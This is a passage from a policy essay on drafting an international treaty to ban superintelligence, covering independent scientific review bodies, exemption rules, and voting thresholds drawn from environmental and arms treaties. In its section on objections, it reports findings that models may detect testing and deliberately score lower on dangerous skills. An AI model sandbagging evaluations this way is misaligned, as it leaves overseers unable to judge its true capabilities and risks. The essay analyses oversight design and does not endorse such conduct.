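Under the Stockholm Convention, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee makes recommendations to the parties. Its 31 members are all government-designated experts. When a government proposes a chemical, the committee checks it against screening criteria, writes a risk profile, and then compares ways of controlling it. Each stage usually takes a year. The parties then consider the committee's recommendation and can vote on it if they fail to agree.

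The parties have added about 25 chemicals or groups of chemicals since 2009 and have not finally rejected any that the committee recommended for control, though they postponed part of one listing from 2015 to 2017. This record makes the committee look a little better than it is, since its members have a good idea of what governments will accept, and weak proposals tend to be dropped before they reach the parties.

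The parties have followed the committee less closely on exemptions. Even after accepting its findings about a chemical's danger, they have bargained over who could keep using it. In 2016 the committee recommended a ban on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use as flame retardants and plasticisers, and named no exempt uses. The parties adopted the ban in 2017 with exemptions for leather, lubricants, paints, adhesives and several other uses. India fought the ban on endosulfan in the committee and accepted it in 2011 only after the parties had exempted a long list of crops and pests.

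An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring the review body's approval for any exemption, while leaving the parties free to refuse one that the body had approved. The body would have to work faster than the Stockholm committee, however. UV-328 took three years from proposal to ban, and an applicant with a two-year exemption needs an answer in months.

### What exists for AI in 2026

The newest body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) appoints the panel's 40 members for three years in a personal capacity and bars them from covering military AI. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs as needed. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel will not set rules or enforce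 standards. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report, published in July, that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel also relies on what developers disclose, since its founding resolution gives it no right to inspect a model or a company's records. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

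Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. They summarise published research, do not recommend particular policies, and have no right to examine unreleased models.

The Sanders-Casar bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board. Sanders and Casar describe its job as giving "independent scientific and technical advice" to the new federal department, which would monitor advanced systems and enforce the ban. Their summary does not say who would appoint the board or whether the department would have to respond to its advice.

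In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give a team of independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic already works with such evaluators, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

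On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to go further. According to InfoCom, he called for mandatory tests by state agencies or licensed third parties, and for a power to block the training or use of a model that exceeds set capability limits without matching safeguards. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, which would give evaluators some time to work. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

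His company's draft bill, which it sent to members of Congress that autumn, was weaker. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the model foreseeably threatened, in the near future, to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An exempt medical model that had slowly become a general system would not meet that test.

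| Body | Access to unreleased models | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | No right of access | Report |
| International AI Safety Report | No right of access | Report |
| Sanders-Casar advisory board (proposed) | Unspecified; the department would monitor systems | Advise the department |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic (voluntary) | Yes | Check practices and report |
| Evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill (proposed) | Yes, through regular reviews | Report to Commerce, which can go to court |

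Only the evaluators see models before release, and none of these bodies can decide anything. Under the MIRI draft treaty, published by If Anyone Builds It, embedded auditors would report to the Executive Council while keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Only the United States and China would sit on the council at first, so other parties might never learn what the auditors found.

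### Making the body independent

The UN's method of appointing its scientific panel on AI is a good start. The Secretary-General picked 40 names from more than 2,600 applicants in an open call, with no more than two members from any country or employer, and the General Assembly appointed them. The panel includes two Americans, but the United States still voted against the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay also against and Ukraine abstaining after it raised a possible conflict of interest involving a Russian nominee. The American delegate called the selection "nontransparent" and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies, the Inquirer reports.

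The United States and China would have to trust the review body in a superintelligence treaty, since most of the work it judged would be theirs. Each could be allowed to strike a few names from a long list, without giving reasons, before the other parties chose members from the rest. Members should serve one long term that nobody can renew or cut short, so that they have no reason to please the governments that appointed them. The UN panel lacks this protection because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in a review due by 2027.

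How the evaluators get paid may matter even more. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, large developers would hire their own independent evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace a strict one with a lenient one.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues changed this for a random half of the factories in their sample. They assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

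An AI treaty could copy this by charging exemption holders a fee and letting the review body assign the evaluators. The experiment cannot show whether the fund, the assignment or the rechecks contributed most, so a drafter should include all three. Rechecking AI evaluations will be harder, since two honest teams can get different results from the same model.

Review bodies need rules for handling conflicts of interest as well as disclosure forms. The UN requires members of its scientific panel on AI to disclose financial, professional and personal interests on an ongoing basis. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the preliminary report contains no declarations by individual members. It names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They do not claim that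 anyone has captured the panel, but they recommend a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on when a member must step aside. They also favour itemised public disclosure, such as the European Medicines Agency's searchable database.

The panel's working rules also lacked detail from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, let a plenary of all member states set their rules on conflicts and reports. Government control has its own danger, since governments also approve the climate panel's summary line by line. The UN says that nobody in the organisation reviews or approves the AI panel's findings. This is the better rule, but it appears in the FAQ and not in the founding resolution. A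 drafter who wants it should put it in the treaty.

The review body should see what the inspectors see, including the training code, data, compute records and the model itself. It also needs to hear from staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive company information. Whoever is right, a treaty should make it an offence to punish an employee for answering an evaluator's questions.

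The review body should have to publish its conclusions, the reasons for them and any dissent. Exemption holders could ask it to black out trade secrets and dangerous details, but not the conclusions. If the parties or the holder could see a negative finding before publication and delay it, they would have time to negotiate over the wording.

A clause that gives effect to these choices could read:

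"No exemption may begin or continue without a favourable finding by the Review Body. Its members serve one term of six years. No member may judge a case involving an organisation that has employed or paid that member in the past three years, or in which that member holds a financial interest. The Body assigns all evaluators and pays them from a common fund. Holders must give it access to systems, records and staff. The Body publishes each finding, with any dissent, when it informs the parties."

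### Scientific consensus as a legal condition

The ban itself also raises the question of who judges the evidence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed it. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would certify the consensus or how many scientists would have to agree.

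A drafter who copied the phrase "broad scientific consensus" into a treaty would leave governments to argue over whether consensus existed. An impatient government could produce a letter with 500 signatures, and its opponents could produce another. The UN panel would be a problematic judge. Ressa has told reporters that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), but Tucker and colleagues note that the panel has published no threshold for consensus and has not explained how it handles minority views. Its mandate doesn't include certifying anything, and companies would object that a co-chair had already signed a call for the ban.

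American courts have applied a similar condition. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), judges admitted scientific evidence only if the method had gained general acceptance in its field. The party offering the evidence had to prove that acceptance, and the judge ruled on it after hearing experts. Since 1993, federal courts have treated acceptance as one factor among several, partly because the old test kept out sound new methods. A superintelligence treaty can tolerate that fault because a mistaken certificate would do much more harm than waiting too long.

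Governments may keep a ban even after scientists recommend a safe way to relax it, as the International Whaling Commission did. Its 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling came with a promise to review it on the best scientific advice by 1990. The Scientific Committee developed a method for setting safe catch limits and unanimously recommended it, but the commission did not adopt it in 1993, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but kept the moratorium because many members opposed whaling on other grounds. Japan cited the failure to reopen commercial whaling when it left. A treaty should therefore state that scientific consensus is necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban, as the statement does by also requiring public support.

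The condition for ending the ban in the MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) is harder to certify because it requires the risks of misuse and geopolitical instability to be gone, as well as the risk of extinction. Computer scientists might one day agree that a design is controllable, but they have no special knowledge of whether it would lead to war.

A workable version would specify how many scientists must agree and on what. For example, four-fifths of the review body, including most of the members who have never worked for an AI company, would have to sign a finding that a particular method of building superintelligence keeps it under human control. The body would publish the evidence and invite criticism for a year before the parties voted. If the scientists remained divided, the ban would stay. Supporters of faster development will object that this gives the most worried scientists a veto,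 and to some extent it does.

### Objections to scientific review

Few people understand advanced AI, and critics will point out that most of them have worked for the companies under review. David Luan, then head of Amazon's general AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a very large computing budget, according to a note published by If Anyone Builds It. The UN panel includes members from the private sector. A treaty that barred everyone with company experience from reviewing evidence would exclude the people most likely to recognise a misleading test result.

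But judging an exempt system takes different skills from building a leading one. University scientists can tell whether a protein model was trained on anything other than proteins, and statisticians can check a comparison with smaller systems. People with recent company ties can give evidence and answer questions without voting. The three-year rule would exclude some good members, which seems acceptable on a body of 20 or 30. Shares need a stricter rule than past jobs, because a former employee may still hold stock whose value depends on the ruling.

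Experts also disagree about how serious the risk is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A review body that had to agree on the probability of such outcomes would be unlikely to finish a report.

An exemption review rarely depends on whether scientists agree about extinction risk. Scientists who disagree about that can still agree that a weather model has started to write software, or that a smaller system does the job equally well. Where they can't agree, the case is decided by the burden of proof, which is on the exemption holder. The published finding should set out the disagreement, because the parties would learn little about the most important cases from a report that includes only what everyone accepts. Disagreement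 about extinction risk is a bigger problem when deciding whether to lift the ban, because that decision is about the risk itself.

The hardest problem for any review body is that tests can miss abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models may detect when they are being tested and score lower on dangerous skills as a result, whether or not they were instructed to. Models can also score too high on ordinary tests because they have memorised the answers. Researchers can train a separate program on a model's internal signals to estimate whether it is being honest, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them access to those signals.

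Evaluators would therefore learn more from their tests if they had better access to a model and trained it further to draw out hidden skills, but neither step can prove that the model lacks an ability. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, conclude that regulating models case by case will fail. In response to Amodei's November proposals, they argued that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports.

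The objection probably holds for a body that can license any system it believes to be safe. It has less force against a body that can only refuse, because a system that passes review must still stay under the compute ceiling and within the limits on training data. If testers miss a dangerous skill in a protein model trained on biological data with 10^24 FLOP, the mistake is serious but limited by the model's size and what it has learned. If they miss one in a general system trained with a hundred times as much compute, nobody can say how bad the mistake would be, so the review body should never have the power to approve such a system.

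## Voting rules for changing the permitted list

A review body can refuse an exemption, but the parties vote on those it approves and on whether to end existing ones. Drafters often ask for a supermajority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes, because it sounds strict, but this makes exemptions harder to end as well as harder to add.

### One threshold, three results

Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, every party votes, and every decision needs three-quarters of the votes. A proposal then needs 75 votes, so any 26 parties can defeat it.

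Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and any change to the permitted list needs 75 votes. If someone proposes an exemption for AI tutors, 26 governments can block it. If the exemption already exists and has no end date, ending it also needs 75 votes, so 26 governments that like the tutors can keep it, even if the other 74 think the system has become dangerous. If the exemption has a sunset clause, extending it needs 75 votes, so 26 opponents can end it even though 74 governments want it to continue.

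A high voting threshold limits exemptions if a failed vote leaves the AI system banned, but protects them if a failed vote leaves it legal. A drafter who wants a short permitted list should therefore make it hard to add, widen or extend an exemption and easy to remove one.

Removal can be too easy, however. If an exemption passes 75 to 25 and 25 votes are enough to remove it, the losing side could repeal it the next day, so no hospital would rely on it. The lowest workable threshold for removal is therefore 26, which means an exemption survives only while three-quarters of the parties support it. With a threshold of 51, at least 26 of the original supporters would have to change their minds before it could be removed. A simple majority is the better choice if exemptions also expire, because 26 opponents can then block each renewal anyway.

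The drafter has to specify whether adding an exemption takes three-quarters of all parties or three-quarters of those voting. If the treaty counts only votes cast, and 60 of 100 parties vote, 45 governments can add an exemption. If it counts all parties, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Additions should need three-quarters of all parties and removals a majority of those voting, so that low attendance never reduces the number of votes needed to add an exemption or increases the number needed to remove one.

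### The whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission keeps its binding rules on catches in a document called the Schedule. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes, while a resolution needs only a simple majority, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to halt commercial whaling. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. Membership had roughly doubled in a few years, partly because opponents of whaling had encouraged countries with no whaling industry to join.

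In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero until it adopted others. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, so whaling countries had previously been able to block a cut with just over a quarter of the votes. Their opponents can now block an increase with the same share.

In 2006 supporters of whaling won a vote by 33 to 32 on a declaration that called the moratorium on commercial whaling "no longer necessary" (Scoop, *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*). The moratorium stayed in place because lifting it would have taken 53 votes, as an Australian senator noted in Scoop's *Diplomacy maintains the status quo on whaling*. In 2018 Japan proposed letting a simple majority change the rules, and lost, according to the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada*. Under Japan's proposal,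 the 33 votes of 2006 would have been enough to reopen commercial whaling. An AI treaty should therefore make changing a voting rule take at least as many votes as the rule itself requires.

The whaling convention also lets a government opt out of a Schedule change by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland had not objected, but it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that had the same effect as an objection.

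The opt-out probably made the whaling moratorium easier to pass, since the countries that cared most could exempt themselves. The ban still saved a great many whales, because small-scale hunting by a few countries does not undo the recovery elsewhere. But a single country opting out of a superintelligence ban could defeat its purpose. An AI treaty can safely let governments opt out only in the stricter direction, by refusing to permit an exempt system on their own territory.

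The International Whaling Commission's main exemption shows what can go wrong when extensions are hard to win. Indigenous hunters in Alaska, Greenland and a few other places may take limited numbers of whales under quotas that used to expire every few years, and renewing a quota took three-quarters of the votes. In 2002 Japan and its allies blocked the bowhead quota for Alaskan and Russian hunters, mainly because the commission had refused Japan a quota for its own coastal towns. A special meeting restored the bowhead quota five months later.

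In 2018 the commission agreed to renew these quotas automatically every six years if its scientists find the hunt sustainable and the hunters ask for no change. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) describes the 2024 meeting as the first test of this arrangement. Automatic renewal suits a hunt that stays much the same for decades, but it would be a poor rule for AI systems. A treaty could instead require any government that votes against a favourable finding by the review body to publish its reasons, which would at least make this kind of bargaining embarrassing.

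### Adjustments and annexes

Parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot opt out of its adjustments, which change the timetable for chemicals it already covers. An adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. It then binds every party after six months, with no need for ratification. In 1987 the parties agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Through adjustments in 1990 and 1992, they moved to a nearly complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996. They have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably made it harder for one or two governments to hold out.

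The double majority protects developed countries more than developing ones. The protocol has roughly 150 developing and 50 developed parties, so if all of them vote, a two-thirds majority is 134. Developing countries could reach that number alone, but they would also need a majority of developed countries. If all 50 developed countries voted yes, they would still need 84 developing ones, which is already more than half of 150. The separate majority requirement for developing countries therefore matters only when fewer than about 100 of them vote.

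An AI treaty could use the same device by dividing the parties into countries with large AI developers and countries without them. If the first group had ten members, five could block an exemption by refusing to support it, even if all the other parties wanted it. This would make exemptions hard to add, but the same five could also block a tighter limit.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust limits on chemicals it already covers, but adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed on an amendment to phase down HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in refrigerators, and the United States ratified it six years later. An AI treaty should define training broadly enough at the start that the parties can bring new methods under the treaty's limits by adjustment.

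The Chemical Weapons Convention has one voting rule for amending its main text and another for technical changes to its annexes, which include the lists of chemicals. An amendment to the main text needs a majority of all parties in favor and none against. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a technical change, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. A single objector can therefore delay a technical change but can't block it.

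In 2018 attackers used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposal. The full conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Twenty months from first proposal to taking effect is quick for a treaty with 193 parties, but a fixed compute ceiling could loosen about sixfold in that time.

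Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft could borrow this distinction between amendments and technical changes. The short procedure for technical changes would work well for tightening a limit, but it would be dangerous for adding to the permitted list, because a small foreign ministry that overlooked a proposal for 90 days would be counted as approving a new exemption. The convention already excludes some provisions from the short procedure, such as its rules on challenge inspections, which let one party demand a check of another's site. An AI treaty should exclude additions to the permitted list too.

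### Consensus and asbestos

Under the Rotterdam Convention, exporters of listed hazardous chemicals need the importing country's informed consent. Listing a chemical does not ban it, but the parties can list one only by consensus and cannot resort to a vote if they fail to reach it.

The convention's scientific committee has found that chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, meets the criteria for listing, but the parties failed to list it at all ten regular meetings from 2006 to 2025. The next meeting is due in 2027. The convention now has more than 160 parties, and usually only a handful have objected. Russia and Kazakhstan, which both mine chrysotile, have been among the most persistent. India, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe have also objected, as did Canada until 2012. In 2023 a group including Switzerland and Australia proposed a new annex that the parties could add to by a three-quarters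 vote, but the parties have not adopted it.

The Stockholm Convention shows how much the fallback vote matters. Its parties meet alongside those of the Rotterdam Convention, and most governments belong to both. In May 2015 they again failed to list chrysotile under the Rotterdam rules. At the same session they voted to ban pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, under the Stockholm Convention, despite India's opposition.

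A consensus rule would let any one government block additions to an AI treaty's permitted list, which is probably too strict. Among 100 parties, there will usually be one with a grievance against the applicant's country, and a cancer project would depend on that government's goodwill.

### A council of two, or of fifteen

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council consists of the United States and China and makes its own decisions by consensus. A supermajority rule would be no stricter than a simple majority in a council of two, since a simple majority, two-thirds and three-quarters all require both votes. With three members, two-thirds would require two votes and three-quarters would require all three. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, but as long as it works by consensus, each new member gets a veto.

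A second version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and all the parties elect the other ten.

| Decision | Council of two | Council of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Grant an exemption | The technical body decides, unless either country vetoes it | Two-thirds, or 10 votes if all attend |
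| Change a training limit | The technical body decides, unless either country vetoes it | A majority of members voting |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Both countries must approve | A majority |
| Amend the treaty text | Both countries must agree; other parties may only recommend | All parties, with no votes against |

The two-member version has the wrong default, because an exemption stands unless one of the countries objects. Ending an exemption is harder, since either country can veto the technical body's decision to remove it, and the council can act on its own only by consensus. The draft does not say whether a country may veto an exemption years after it began. If it may not, either country could keep using an exemption that the other once backed but now wants to end.

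Emergency changes have a similar problem. The Director-General may change a training limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Suppose the technical body discovers that a new method makes runs of 10^24 FLOP dangerous and cuts the limit to 10^23. After 30 days the old limit returns unless both countries approve the cut, so either can restore it by doing nothing. The emergency limit should instead stay in force until the council votes to lift it.

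The draft seems to require that American and Chinese inspectors still approve each exempt run, but this check depends on rivalry between the two countries. If companies in both countries want the same exemption, neither government has much reason to object, and no other party has a vote. The other parties can attend a review conference every three years, but the two council members can rewrite the treaty without them.

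In the 15-member version, it is easier to raise the limit for everyone than to exempt one project. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could be enough to raise the 10^24 FLOP limit, while an exemption for a single medical model needs two-thirds. A company that lost the vote on its exemption could then push for a higher limit instead. This version also automatically approves training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the agency does not reply within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline.

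A drafter can fix both versions by applying the high threshold to any change that permits something previously forbidden, whatever the parties call it. Raising a ceiling or narrowing the definition of superintelligence would then need as many votes as a new exemption. Some proposals will tighten one restriction and loosen another, such as one that replaces a compute limit with a skills test. The parties should have to split these proposals or, if they can't, apply the high threshold.

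### What needs Parliament's approval

British ministers fill in the details of an act by making regulations. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses of Parliament must vote for a regulation before it takes effect. Under the negative procedure, it stands unless either House votes it down, usually within 40 days. The House of Commons last voted one down in 1979.

ControlAI's bill requires the Home Secretary to use the affirmative procedure to add a skill to the four prohibited ones, to add a forbidden research aim alongside automated AI research, or to remove a computing supplier from the register of those that must report on their customers. All other regulations follow the negative procedure, including those that set the precautions AI developers must take and those that add to the resources the government monitors.

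Two of these choices suit a ban, since removing a supplier loosens control and needs a vote, while monitoring a new resource tightens control and does not. The rules for skills and precautions are less helpful. A minister must win two votes to add a fifth dangerous skill, but can usually weaken the precautions if Parliament does nothing. The rule on skills makes sense because a new skill widens an offence that carries life imprisonment, but there is no similar reason to let a minister weaken precautions without a vote. The bill could require the affirmative procedure for any regulation that relaxes a precaution and keep the negative procedure for stricter rules.

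A government with a majority in the Commons seldom loses an affirmative vote, so the procedure provides a public debate but does little to block changes. The four original skills are better protected because the bill obliges the Home Secretary to specify them, so dropping one would require a new act.

The clause on research aims also contains a cross-referencing error. It applies the affirmative procedure to regulations made under its own subsection instead of the previous one, which contains the power to add aims. A court would probably read the clause as the drafters intended, but a company facing prosecution would raise the error.

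The 2025 US Senate bill requires the same approval to loosen its definition of an advanced system as to tighten it. The definition, which starts at 10^26 operations, can change only if Congress approves a rule from the Secretary of Energy, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary site. This would make the threshold hard to raise, but just as hard to lower when training methods improve.

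### When the rule blocks tightening

The main objection to voting rules that make a treaty hard to change is that they also make it hard to tighten. Suppose researchers find a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute. The compute ceiling should fall tenfold, but if every change needs a three-quarters vote, governments whose companies use the new method could block the cut with just over a quarter of the votes.

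The International Whaling Commission's three-quarters rule has blocked a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay first suggested in the late 1990s. In 2024 the vote was 40 to 14 in favour, one vote short, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024). *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, by the campaign group EIA, reports that the same meeting backed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 to 12. In October 2026 the sanctuary fell four votes short. Supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg had not come to the meeting in Tasmania, Greenpeace told the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

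Under a three-quarters rule, one vote against cancels three in favour, so a country needs few allies to block a change. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially, but it has pressed for an end to the whaling moratorium. Asked in 2024 about a possible deal with Japan, its commissioner pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?", according to *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a release from the conservation group OceanCare. Aid does not prove that anyone bought a vote. But in a body of 100 members, a country that wanted to keep an AI exemption could more easily afford aid to the 26 governments needed to block its removal than to the 75 it would need if keeping the exemption required a three-quarters vote.

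Requiring consensus makes tightening even harder. The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) reports that a proposal to give emperor penguins special protection under the Antarctic Treaty failed in May 2026 after China opposed it, with Russia's support. The 27 members of the separate commission for Antarctic marine life have not agreed on a new protected area since 2016, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026). In 2024 they also failed to agree on renewing a rule that spread the krill catch over several areas, so it lapsed. The fleets then reached the overall catch limit early in 2025 and 2026.

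These cases are good evidence against using one high threshold for everything, but not against a high threshold for exemptions, because votes to tighten the rules can have a lower one. A simple majority could end an exemption. Lowering the general ceiling, which affects every developer, could require the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds majority, counting only the parties present.

A low threshold for tightening has its own danger. A majority could cut the ceiling in a panic, or to hurt a rival's industry, and it would then take 75 votes to undo the mistake. The treaty could allow a simple majority to reverse any tightening within its first year, after which the higher threshold would apply. It could also require a finding from the review body before the parties lower a limit. A clause on these lines might read:

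"Any decision that permits what this Treaty previously prohibited requires the votes of three-quarters of all parties. A majority of parties voting may end or narrow an exemption. Two-thirds of parties voting may lower a limit in Annex A, and a simple majority may reverse that decision within one year. No party may exclude itself from a decision that ends an exemption or lowers a limit. Changing this Article requires the votes of three-quarters of all parties."

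### A veto or a vote

The United States and China would want a veto over any change to the permitted list. A veto over additions does the ban no harm, since it can only keep the list short, but a veto over removals would let either country protect its own exemptions. Neither would give up that power easily. Without it, an American president would have to tell the Senate that a majority of foreign governments could end an exemption on which American hospitals relied.

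Smaller states would want a vote because they would share the danger from a bad exemption, while most of the profit would go to American and Chinese companies. The two-member version gives them no vote. The 15-member version might give them more power than the United States or China would accept, because the other 13 members could approve an exemption over the objections of both.

Negotiators could require the agreement of both countries and three-quarters of all parties to add an exemption. Removals are harder to settle, and the two countries may insist on keeping their veto. A two-year sunset clause would then limit the damage from a bad exemption, because either country could veto its early removal but could not use the veto to extend it past its expiry date.

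The vetoes would still invite the kind of bargaining that held up the bowhead quota. The United States could refuse to extend the exemption for a Chinese medical project until China supported an American one, and both projects might end up with exemptions that neither country would have approved on the merits. The other parties would gain nothing from such a deal, which is a good reason to require their votes.

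## What each device costs in support

A government that dislikes the treaty's voting rules, or any of the other devices, can refuse to join. Strict terms may drive countries away, but loose terms may attract countries that sign and then carry on much as before. A drafter deciding whether to tighten the exemptions in a superintelligence ban therefore needs to know which countries would leave if they were tightened and which would leave if they stayed loose.

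### Strict treaties and easy ones

In the early 1990s several scholars noticed that governments keep most of their treaty promises, though other governments rarely punish violations. They concluded that treaties need good management, such as technical help and ways to settle disputes, more than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They imagined a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after the board has cut their rehearsals by three-quarters, but doesn't notice that they have switched to easier music.

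Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far governments must depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each could gain by cheating. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation. Even if the threat is permanent retaliation, the largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37 per cent.

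Downs and colleagues drew their main evidence from US arms control agreements since 1945. The 1972 SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at the number the two sides had already built or begun. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The agreements signed around the end of the Cold War went much further without strong enforcement. START, for example, cut warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues doubt that these agreements count as deep cooperation, because the Soviet system was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. Their reading is reasonable, but it removes the best evidence against their theory.

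A superintelligence ban would be very deep by this measure, because companies are spending enormous sums on the work it would stop. Each exemption makes the ban shallower. A generous exemption for medical models returns part of what a government gave up, so the government has less reason to cheat, but the ban also changes less.

A rule that demands a lot is easier to enforce if breaches are easy to see. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. The next agreement required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, and detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues report that almost every owner complied, although the tanks took up cargo space. A compute ceiling that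 inspectors check at the data centre resembles the tank rule, while a promise to use a general model only for medicine is closer to the discharge limit because breaches are harder to see.

### Why countries leave

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an environmental treaty that nobody could enforce. Suppose each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs the country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. In a group of *k* countries that does what is best for its members, each cuts *k* units, because each unit benefits all *k* of them.

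If one member leaves a group of ten, it cuts one unit instead of ten, which saves it 49.5. The other nine now cut nine units each. The departing country loses the benefit of 18 units of cuts, nine of its own and nine of theirs, so it comes out 31.5 ahead. A member of a group of four also gains by leaving. In a group of three, the savings and the losses are both 4, so the group is stable. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, similarly reports that in the standard models only small groups are stable, and they achieve little. He adds that some real agreements have more members and more success than the models predict.

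This model fits a superintelligence ban only in part. A country that leaves a pollution treaty still benefits from the other members' cuts, but a country that leaves a superintelligence ban helps restart a race that could kill its own citizens. A government that believes in the danger therefore has little to gain by leaving while the others hold back. A government that doubts the danger sees mainly the lost profits, and Barrett's arithmetic is about right for it. How much support strict exemptions lose therefore depends a great deal on how many governments believe that superintelligence is dangerous.

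A treaty can also penalize countries that stay outside it. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Barrett, who had argued in 1994 that the protocol might have achieved little more than countries would have done without it, later gave that rule much of the credit for its almost universal membership. An AI treaty could similarly forbid its members to sell advanced chips to countries outside it. This would work well against countries that buy their chips but poorly against those that can make their own.

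### Letting countries differ

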